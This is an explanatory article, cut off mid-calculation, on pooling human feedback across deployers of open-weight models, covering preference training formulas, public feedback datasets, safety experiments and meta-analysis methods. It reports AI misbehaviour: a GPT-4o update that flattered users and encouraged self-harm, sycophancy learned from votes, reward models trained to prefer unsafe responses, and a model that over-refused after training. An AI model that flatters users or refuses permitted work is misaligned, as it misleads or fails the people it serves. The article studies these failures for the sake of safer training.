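# Pooling human feedback data across model deployers for safer post-training

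## What is human feedback data, and why is it scattered?

Human feedback data records how people judged a language model's responses, or what went wrong when they used the model. Developers, the organisations that train and release models, need this data for post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant that behaves as they have chosen. Before post-training, a model can continue any passage fluently, but nothing steers it towards true answers or away from dangerous ones. Developers usually start post-training with example questions and answers, then use people's judgements of which response is better. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers use these judgements to pursue objectives such as helpfulness, refusal of illegal requests and avoidance of misinformation.

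A company that sells access to a closed model also runs it, or at least controls how users reach it, so it can collect feedback in one place. With an open-weight model, anyone the licence allows can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run them. People often call such models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, because their developers seldom release the training data. A deployer is an organisation that runs a model for users, whether or not it trained the model. Thousands of deployers now run the same few families of open-weight models, and each gathers its own ratings, test results and complaints. The proposal is that they pool those records to train safer models.

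### From one click to new weights

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on an open-weight model. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the assistant answers that a normal dose is fine. This is wrong, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The customer's doctor has warned them about this, so they click the thumbs-down icon.

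The pharmacy's software stores the conversation, any hidden instructions the pharmacy placed before it, the model's version, the time and the click. The click provides little information because the log doesn't record the reason for it, and the customer might equally have disliked the answer's tone or length.

Most training methods also need a comparison, which a single click does not supply. To get one, the pharmacy can have the model write a second response to the same question and ask a reviewer which is better. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach is used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The reviewer judges only that the chosen response is better than the other, so both may be wrong.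 Some interfaces ask for finer judgements, on a scale of up to eight points, but trainers commonly reduce these to which response was preferred. Some algorithms do not need pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, for instance, learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

From here the pair can take two routes into the weights. On the older route, the trainer first builds a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects those scores to human choices:

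P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the ibuprofen example, A is the response that warns the customer against taking it and B is the one that says it is fine. An untrained reward model might give A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of being the preferred response. The trainer measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reviewer's actual choice. The reviewer chose A, so the error is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the trainer adjusts the reward model to reduce it. If the scores later become 1.8 for A and −0.2 for B, the difference is 2, the probability is 88% and the error is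 about 0.13.

Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses matters. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a 1.8 from one deployer's reward model can't be directly compared with a 1.8 from another's.

Once the reward model is trained, the assistant generates new responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the score tends to produce odd text that scores well but isn't useful.

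The second route is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

The prompt is x, the chosen response y₊ and the rejected response y₋. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probabilities lowers the loss by the same amount. The trainer averages L over all pairs. The formula uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with β times the logarithm of π/π₀ in place of the reward score. At the start of training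 the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the warning more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the false reassurance. After training on thousands of such pairs, the pharmacy has new weights for its assistant, which now responds slightly differently to customers.

Trainers prefer on-policy data, which is feedback on responses written by the model being trained or, in looser usage, by a closely related model. Models tend to phrase things differently and make different errors, and Lambert cites research in which on-policy data worked notably better for training than popular datasets that mix responses from many models. Pooling many deployers' records would create this kind of mixture unless the deployers ran closely related models.

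Buying this data is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and many teams new to the method skip human data and use another model as the judge. Deployers, by contrast, collect clicks as a by-product of running their services, which is a large part of the appeal of pooling. However, a click from a hurried customer is less useful than a judgement from a trained reviewer.

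### Preference, red-team and incident data

The warfarin pair is preference data, a record of which of two or more responses a person judged better. Paid annotators produce much of it, and users produce the rest. It is plentiful and fits directly into the formulas above, but a model trained on it learns whatever the judges rewarded. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases a model can pick up this way, since people tend to favour responses that flatter or agree with them, even when those responses are less truthful. Preference data therefore makes a model safer only to the extent that the judges noticed the danger and cared about it.

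Red-team data comes from people who try to make a model misbehave. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count these testers among the "data workers" whose labour the industry tends to overlook, and note the strain of long exposure to disturbing material. A useful record contains the text of the attack, perhaps over many turns, the exact model and settings, the response, and a judgement of whether the attack worked. A trainer can turn the record into a preference pair by ranking a safe response above the harmful one. It can also serve as a test, because anyone with the same weights can run the same attack on the next version. Open weights make red-teaming more realistic because testers can use the same public tools as real attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,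 count this as a benefit of open release. But testers find what they think to look for, and their successes don't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

Incident data fills some of that gap. It covers harm or misbehaviour in real use, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Support staff, affected users, journalists and outside researchers all produce it, usually as a narrative describing what the system did, in what setting, who was harmed, the suspected cause and the remedy. The conversation is often missing, so developers can't train on the report directly. The report is more useful for identifying failures to reproduce, test for and write new training pairs about.

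One event can produce all three kinds of data. The customer's click starts a preference pair. If a pharmacist spots the bad advice and logs it, the same exchange is also a near miss. A tester who then tries fifty other drug combinations produces red-team data, which may be the most valuable of the three for safety.

### Where the records end up

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies already on other people's machines stay there, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer can no longer observe or trace how its weights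 are used once they are released, so it doesn't receive evidence of failures. They add that corrected weights don't reliably reach users, because each deployer decides whether to install them.

The evidence exists all the same, in pieces.

| Who | What it can log | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | Requests for model files; which models descend from which | Anything about use |
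| Routing service that passes requests to hosts | Time, model, host, length of text, cancelled requests | The users' verdicts, often the text too |
| Hosting firm | Prompts and responses, if its contracts let it keep them | What the user thought or did next |
| Application builder | Conversations, clicks, complaints | Failures in other applications |
| Company or public body running its own copy | All of this for its own users | Everyone else's experience |
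| Developer | Paid annotation; feedback from its own chat service | Use on other organisations' machines |

A single useful record may be split between companies. If the pharmacy rents the model from a host, the host knows which version and settings produced the answer, but only the pharmacy knows about the click. Those settings can matter, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how providers offer one nominal model through different infrastructure. Some intermediaries also keep little data for analysis. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 60 providers, drew on timings, model names and token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word) but no text. OpenRouter's software sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, and only for users who had agreed to this in return for a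 discount.

Customisation scatters the data further. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a hosting firm, announced in autumn 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' own modified models. Complaints about those models concern weights that the original developer has never seen. Many organisations also choose open weights because sensitive data must stay on their premises, a use that Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of openness. Hospitals and public agencies are likely examples. Developers could learn the most about serious harm from these organisations' records, but these organisations also have the strongest reasons not to share them.

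Downloads give one measure of how much open models are used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main download site, and found that cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, accounted for about three quarters of the downloads. These counts can overstate use because automated software downloads the same files repeatedly, and they can understate it because a company that downloads a model once may serve it to a million people.

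Surveys and traffic logs capture use that download counts miss. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that, in a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, and 51% of those ran them in production. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of scientific papers in 2026 that relied on a single family of models chose an open-weight one. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on the gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). On the corporate platform of the data company Databricks, their share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). None of these figures is a market share. Each gateway has its own clientele, and Databricks counts only traffic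 to models it hosts. Large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft are probably among the biggest hosts, but they publish no breakdown that Lambert could find.

### What a pool would be

One reason to pool feedback data is that a single deployer may have too little of it to detect rare failures. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and fifty deployers each have 20,000 conversations. Each deployer has about an 18% chance of seeing the failure at all, and one that does will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Together they have a million conversations and can expect ten cases, enough to recognise a pattern, write training pairs and build a test. This calculation assumes that the failure is common to all fifty, which is plausible when they run the same weights but much less so when each has modified its copy.

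A pool is any arrangement in which data from several deployers informs one analysis or training run, even if the raw data stays with each deployer. In the simplest form, deployers remove identifying details, agree on a format and share the files publicly, as the makers of public preference datasets already do. If a pharmacy shared a conversation about warfarin this way, anyone could use it, and the pharmacy could not withdraw it.

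Under controlled access, a custodian holds the records and releases them only to approved applicants, for a stated purpose and under contract. The custodian might release the exchange to a developer working on medical advice, but should refuse someone looking for a customer's health details. The drawback is that somebody must fund the custodian, and contributors must trust its decisions.

In joint training, the warfarin exchange stays on the pharmacy's own machines. The pharmacy computes how its records would change a shared model and sends out only that change, or only scores, a method called federated learning. It can add differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record or person can alter what the pharmacy sends. The other participants would benefit from the warfarin case without reading it, but they would have no direct way to check that it was real.

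## Have shared feedback datasets made models safer?

Anyone who trains a language model can already download millions of conversations and votes that other organisations collected. Trainers have combined these collections many times, which has improved models' general ability and produced better reward models. The effect on safety is less clear, and models trained on at least one large public collection learn unsafe behaviour unless someone corrects its labels first. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which they pooled live feedback from several deployers, trained a model on it and tested its safety. The evidence comes from public datasets, which are only a rough substitute for deployers' own records.

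### What is already public

ShareLM is the public collection most like a pool. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, describe a browser extension that records a volunteer's chats with open models on different websites. The extension keeps each chat on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, so they can rate or delete it, and then sends it to a server that removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The researchers warn against assuming that the remaining text is fully anonymous. They combined these chats with several existing datasets in a single format, for a total of more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models. Over a million of these come from one earlier dataset, WildChat, and the extension still had few users.

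Data collection that relies on volunteers is fragile. ShareGPT, an earlier extension, gathered more than 400,000 conversations with ChatGPT and had published 90,000 of them by the time its service shut down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that deployers could collect conversations themselves, which would scale more easily because users wouldn't have to install anything.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, gives people a reason to take part by offering free access to many models. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in its first nine months, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena has released only part of its data.

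The French government built its own version, compar:IA, partly because so little preference data exists in French. Visitors don't need an account, but they must tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. A language model screens every conversation for personal details, and the team leaves out any conversation it flags, about 5% of them. The July 2026 release contained 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

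Other feedback datasets come from recruited participants. PRISM surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including groups chosen to match the British and American censuses (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). The participants also chatted with 21 models and rated the responses. Meta recruited annotators in five countries for Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 44% of the annotations include a written reason for the choice.

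| Collection | Who gathered it | How | Size | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLM | Researchers at the Hebrew University and MIT | Browser extension, plus existing datasets | Over 2.3 million conversations | Each source keeps its own licence |
| LMArena | The site's operators | Visitors vote between two unnamed models | Two recent releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons | Users accept terms before download (as of 2024) |
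| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | Logs of people's chats with ChatGPT | Over 1 million conversations | Users accept terms before download (as of 2024) |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | Crowdworkers rate responses from 21 models | 1,500 participants | Open |
| Community Alignment | Meta | Annotators choose among four responses | 233,319 comparisons | Open |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | NVIDIA | Annotators compare responses in many tasks and languages | Over 40,000 comparisons | CC-BY-4.0, which allows any use with credit |
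| compar:IA | French culture ministry and digital directorate | Visitors vote between two unnamed models | Over 250,000 votes | Etalab 2.0, the French state's open licence, with limits on training |

The votes in compar:IA are open, but Termignon and colleagues explain that nobody may train on the responses from the closed models or from some of the open-weight ones. A preference pair is of little use for training without its responses. Deployers who pooled customers' comparisons of open and closed models would probably face the same restriction.

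Publishing the data also doesn't mean that many people train on it. By February 2026, 778 people had asked for access to the compar:IA files on Hugging Face. The team had surveyed those who requested access by October 2025, and about a third of the 25 who replied had used the data to train models.

Even the companies that release open models rarely publish the human judgements used to train them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the same material, he says "very few" models do, and gives NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which helped to train its open Nemotron models, as the best examples. The lecture's claim is easier to defend, but HelpSteer may not disprove the chapter's, since a company can release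 one dataset and also train on others that it doesn't release. Community Alignment and compar:IA also come with detailed accounts of their methods, but neither is a record of the feedback used to train a particular model. Outsiders therefore can't trace a major model's behaviour back to the human judgements that influenced it, and most of the evidence comes from researchers who train smaller models themselves.

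### Do larger mixtures help?

Shared feedback datasets improve models' general ability if someone selects the data carefully. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each of five public preference datasets. TuluDPO, a general-purpose mixture, helped most, raising Llama's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0 and Qwen's from 56.6 to 59.6. The researchers then selected pairs from all five datasets to make a new mixture, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and does better on key benchmarks.

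Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. TuluDPO raised Llama's score on it from 46.8 to 56.8, but a dataset made up entirely of programming problems raised it almost as much, to 56.2. Pairs about code are unlikely to have taught the model which popular beliefs are false, so the benchmark is probably measuring something other than honesty. The programming data barely changed Qwen's score.

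Djuhera and colleagues also used a separate reward model to check the labels. In four of the datasets, its ranking matched the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, but the researchers conclude that mislabeled pairs are common and make the trained models worse.

The largest attempt to combine public preference data was aimed at training reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Only about a million of these came from the stage that involved human annotators, and automatic checks selected the rest. The team trained eight reward models on these pairs. One with three billion parameters averaged 77.1 on seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model recognises the better response. The team's previous model,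 with eight billion parameters and trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 69.1. The best of the older open models in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8.

This is good evidence that data from many sources can produce a better reward model. Liu and colleagues list safety among the new models' strengths, but a reward model's safety score measures only how well it picks the safer response from a list. The gain may not carry over to an assistant trained with it. The researchers found, for instance, that as older reward models improved on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, their results on other benchmarks often stayed flat or fell.

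Adding more models to a collection doesn't guarantee more varied responses, either. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries which responses they preferred, and had 21 models answer the same questions. In English, the models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four responses in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained nothing that reflected traditional values, or nothing that put security first. The researchers then asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values. Four training methods learned people's preferences much better from these than from ordinary responses by 21 models. This experiment concerned values, not safety, but it suggests that deployers who run the same few families of models may collect fifty times as many votes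 on responses that are still nearly identical.

### What the votes reward

Before combining datasets, a trainer should know what a model would learn from each one. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding this out without deciding in advance what to look for.

The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's to represent how the two differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into 32 numbers, then approximately reconstructs the difference from them. Only about four of the 32 may be non-zero for a typical pair, which pushes each number to represent one recognisable contrast, or feature, such as whether a response uses emojis. The number is positive if A has more of the feature and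 negative if B does.

The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so for each one the researchers showed a language model five pairs with large values for that feature and asked it to describe how the responses differed. Another language model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the results didn't match the autoencoder's values closely enough.

The last step estimates which features win votes:

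P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and α is a constant. Voters often favour longer responses, and γ accounts for that, so β measures the effect of the feature between responses of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. For example, a value of −31% for refusals means that a response that refuses more than the other wins about 31 percentage points less often than one that refuses less. This is a correlation, so voters may have been reacting to something else that accompanies the feature. That hardly matters for training, because a model can learn from anything that predicts the vote.

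A handful of features achieved, on average, 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, where many annotators explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features most active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Three were LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. The others were HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; votes on Reddit comments; and the preference mixture for Tülu 3, an open model. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, in order to study matters of judgement. Several of the datasets reward opposite behaviour:

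| Behaviour | Rewarded in | Penalised in |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |
| Making flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Using an informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Taking a critical stance and stressing harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Trainers commonly mix feedback datasets that disagree, and a standard reward model can't represent the disagreement. The datasets' effects may cancel out, or the model may change in ways the trainer didn't expect.

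The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. Three of the five features with the largest effects on LMArena votes are potentially unsafe, and the penalty for refusing is the largest. In the pairs the researchers read, where this feature was strongest, one model had typically declined a toxic request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Voters also favoured responses with sexual content, and this held even after the researchers removed every pair that contained a refusal.

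*EvalTree* (2025) found much the same by another method. It used OpenAI's moderation software to find LMArena pairs in which only one response was toxic. Voters chose the toxic response 50.9% of the time and declared no preference in about 21% of cases, so the non-toxic response won only 28%. Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, and some of them probably want to test what they can get a model to say. A pharmacy's customers may vote quite differently, but someone would have to examine their votes to find out.

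The researchers also tested whether they could repair the data. They trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena votes and ran it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They then took up to 1,000 of the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on mathematics, instruction-following and other abilities stayed within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases hold roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the labels had caused much of the low safety score.

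The repaired reward model still fails more than half of the safety questions, and the experiment didn't train an assistant with it. Some evidence suggests that the problem affects assistants too. Movva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, which found that preference training on LMArena data made models less safe.

The votes also affect models that never train on them, because developers compete on LMArena's leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Developers who want a high rating therefore have a reason to make their models refuse less.

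Swapping a label overrules the person who voted. Few people would object if the request was for help with a violent crime, but some of the strongest examples in the LMArena data are requests for crude or sexual fiction, where reasonable people disagree about whether a model should refuse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found the same division in what PRISM's participants wanted from AI, with some asking for guardrails and others rejecting them. Truthfulness was the most popular request, yet only 49% mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. A pool's operator would need a written policy on which preferences to overrule, and the contributors would have to accept that policy.

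### Can one model learn from feedback on another?

Suppose two pharmacy chains run different models, and each collects votes on its own model's responses. The second chain's votes are off-policy for the first chain's model, so they may teach it less than votes on its own responses would. If the first model would almost never have written a rejected response, using DPO to make that response even less likely changes little about how the model behaves with customers. The second chain's data may also never include the mistakes the first model often makes.

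Early results supported this reasoning. Tajwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training methods which use on-policy data generally work better in practice. Later experiments have found exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models, either on their own responses or on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that draws on 17 models. The same software judged every pair, so only the source of the responses differed. They measured how often each trained model's responses beat a set of reference responses, with an adjustment for length:

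| Model | Win rate before training | Change after training on other models' responses | Change after training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 points | −1.6 points |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each model's training had advanced. A model at an early stage benefits from varied responses, since its own are mostly poor. A more advanced model learns more from comparisons between responses it might give. Zephyr's results fit this explanation. After one round of training on other models' responses, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on other models' responses added only 3.0.

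Meta had already put this version of Llama through extensive preference training, and a second round on other models' responses added just 0.1 points. Most deployers run models that the developer has also trained extensively on preferences, so a pool of responses from mixed models would tend to help least with the models they use.

*CroCo* (2026), an experiment on training in several languages, supports the same conclusion. When EuroLLM-9B trained on preference pairs generated by another model, Aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. It did better in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. Poor data can't easily explain the difference, because Aya had improved in 11 of 14 settings by training on its own responses.

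All of these tests measured general quality. The best evidence on safety comes from *More is Less*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They built several preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying where the responses came from and who ranked them. After DPO training, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. GPT-4o scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted each 5 as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so a lower number is safer.

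| Model | Own responses | Pool of 11 models' responses | Original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o's response ranked above the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 25 | 22 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 30 | 27 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 52 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 30 | 35 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 39 | 41 | 66 |

A reward model ranked the responses in the first two columns, so comparing those columns isolates the effect of pooling. Training on a model's own responses gave the safer result in all six cases, with an average success rate of 14% against 22%. Gaps of two or three points mean little alone because each model was tested on only 100 requests, but the two Llama models show a clear difference. The human-labelled pairs, in which people had judged responses from other models, are the closest thing to a pool of deployers' feedback.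 Training on them gave worse results than training on the models' own responses every time, although the judge differed as well as the responses.

The result has two weaknesses. The full results include no score for the models before preference training, so readers can compare the sources of data but can't tell whether any of them made a model safer. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which searches for stock refusal phrases. On that measure, the pool of 11 models matched or beat the model's own responses in all six cases. Models trained on the pool apparently refused explicitly more often, yet GPT-4o rated more of their responses as seriously harmful. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative than a phrase search because they take the whole response into account, but the conflict leaves some doubt about how large the advantage of using a model's own responses is.

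The worst results came from treating a stronger model's response as the correct one and ranking it above the response of the model being trained. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the smaller model's nearly perfectly, which suggests that the model being trained had learned to recognise a writing style rather than what made a response safe. The researchers tried to make the responses harder to tell apart by matching their length and relevance to the prompt and cleaning up their formatting, but none of these changes made much difference to the success rate, so the exact cause remains unknown. This suggests that each pair in a pooled dataset should contain responses from only one model. If most of the chosen responses come from one deployer's model and most of the rejected ones from another's, training may teach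 the difference between the two models.

Human-written text can cause a similar problem. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a small language model first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses. These used phrasing the model would rarely produce, and after training on them, the model refused too often and lost abilities it had gained earlier. The developers then had the model write its own refusals and trained it on those, and it learned to turn down unsafe requests without either side effect.

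Prompts carry over between models much better than responses do. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the safest models were trained on their own responses to prompts from a shared public dataset. Deployers could pool their records in the same way. A customer's question about warfarin and ibuprofen remains useful even if the bad answer came from a retired model, because a trainer can collect several new responses from the current model and have them ranked. The ranking is then the weak point, because a pharmacist can do it well but slowly, while a reward model is faster but may have learned from votes like those on LMArena.

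## How should feedback from different deployers be combined?

Deployers who rank the same responses will often disagree, and whoever runs the pool must decide what a model should learn from their rankings. The simplest method is to add up all the votes, but this lets the deployer with the most traffic outvote everyone else. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when trials of one drug differ in size, patients and results. Their methods keep track of which study each patient came from, and most of these methods work for feedback too. They also help identify when an average isn't worth using.

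### How medicine combines trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. Most use published summaries, but some use individual participant data (IPD), the records of each person in each study. *Meta-analysis using individual participant data* (Burke, Ensor and Riley, 2016) describes two ways to analyse IPD.

In a two-stage analysis, the analysts first estimate the drug's effect separately in each study, along with the variance of that estimate, which measures how much it could vary by chance. They then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

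wᵢ = 1 / vᵢ

θ̂ = Σ wᵢθ̂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here θ̂ᵢ is the estimate from study i, vᵢ is its variance and wᵢ is its weight. Larger studies have smaller variances, so they get more weight. This fixed-effect analysis usually assumes that every study measures the same true effect.

The true effects often differ between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. For instance, a drug may work better in younger patients, and some trials enrol more of them. In a random-effects analysis, statisticians assume that the true effects are spread around an average with variance τ² (tau squared), and they change each study's weight to 1 / (vᵢ + τ²). If τ² is much larger than the individual variances vᵢ, large and small studies get nearly the same weight.

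The best-known way to estimate τ² dates from 1986 and is named after Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird. Kontopantelis (2018), in *A comparison of one-stage vs two-stage individual patient data meta-analysis methods*, gives the formulas for Q and τ². The formula for I² is the one taught by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence:

Q = Σ wᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂)²

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

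I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q × 100%

Q adds up the studies' disagreements with the fixed-effect average. If chance alone caused the disagreements, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of studies, so a higher value suggests heterogeneity. I² is the percentage of the variation between estimates due to heterogeneity. Cochrane's handbook treats values above 75% as considerable heterogeneity, although its chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on fixed thresholds.

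In a one-stage analysis, the analysts fit a single model to every patient's record at once. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a smoker quits, it can take this form:

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = αᵢ + θᵢxᵢⱼ, where θᵢ = θ + uᵢ and uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

The probability that person j in study i quits is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if they received the treatment and 0 if they didn't. Each study has its own baseline, αᵢ, and its own departure from the average effect, uᵢ, which is assumed to be normally distributed.

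Leaving out the separate baselines can give a misleading answer. Burke and colleagues show this with two trials of nicotine gum that enrolled 1,620 people. The gum multiplied the odds of quitting by 1.80 when the model included a baseline for each trial, but by 1.40 when everyone was analyzed as part of a single trial.

The choice between one stage and two usually matters less than these modelling decisions. *Two-stage or not two-stage?* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2023) discusses a meta-analysis of 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections. The estimated odds of infection with the vitamin were 0.88 times those without it in the one-stage analysis and 0.80 times in the two-stage analysis. The gap came from different estimates of τ², and it disappeared when both analyses used the same value.

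Kontopantelis thinks the choice matters more than that. He recommends one-stage models because they did better in his simulations, especially at finding which patients benefit most. Riley and colleagues reply that his one-stage models did better at this because they also used differences between trials, which often have other causes. The reply is convincing for real data, because his simulated trials had no such hidden causes.

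Riley and colleagues recommend one-stage models when most studies are small or record few events. A study with no events has no usable log-odds, so a two-stage analyst commonly adds half an event to it. This would badly distort pooled estimates of rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and each of fifty deployers has 20,000 conversations. About 41 deployers will see no failures. Adding half an event gives each of these an estimated rate of one in 40,000, which is two and a half times the true rate, and the deployers that did see a failure will report even higher rates. A one-stage model uses the actual counts and doesn't need this correction.

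The two-stage method has a practical advantage for common events, because each participant needs to send only an estimate and its variance. Riley and colleagues recommend it when records can't leave the institution that holds them. A hospital could therefore contribute to a pool without sharing any conversations.

### Three deployers who disagree

Suppose three deployers show their users the same two answers to a question. One is cautious, with warnings and a suggestion to check with someone qualified, and the other is direct. The cautious answer gets 800 of 1,000 votes from users of a medical assistant, 3,000 of 10,000 from users of a coding tool, and 1,100 of 2,000 from users of a general assistant.

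Adding the votes gives 4,900 out of 13,000, or 38%, so a reward model trained on the combined votes would learn to score direct answers higher. A two-stage analysis instead starts by converting each percentage to log-odds, the logarithm of votes for divided by votes against. For the medical assistant, the log-odds are log(800/200), or 1.386, with a variance of 1/800 + 1/200, or 0.00625.

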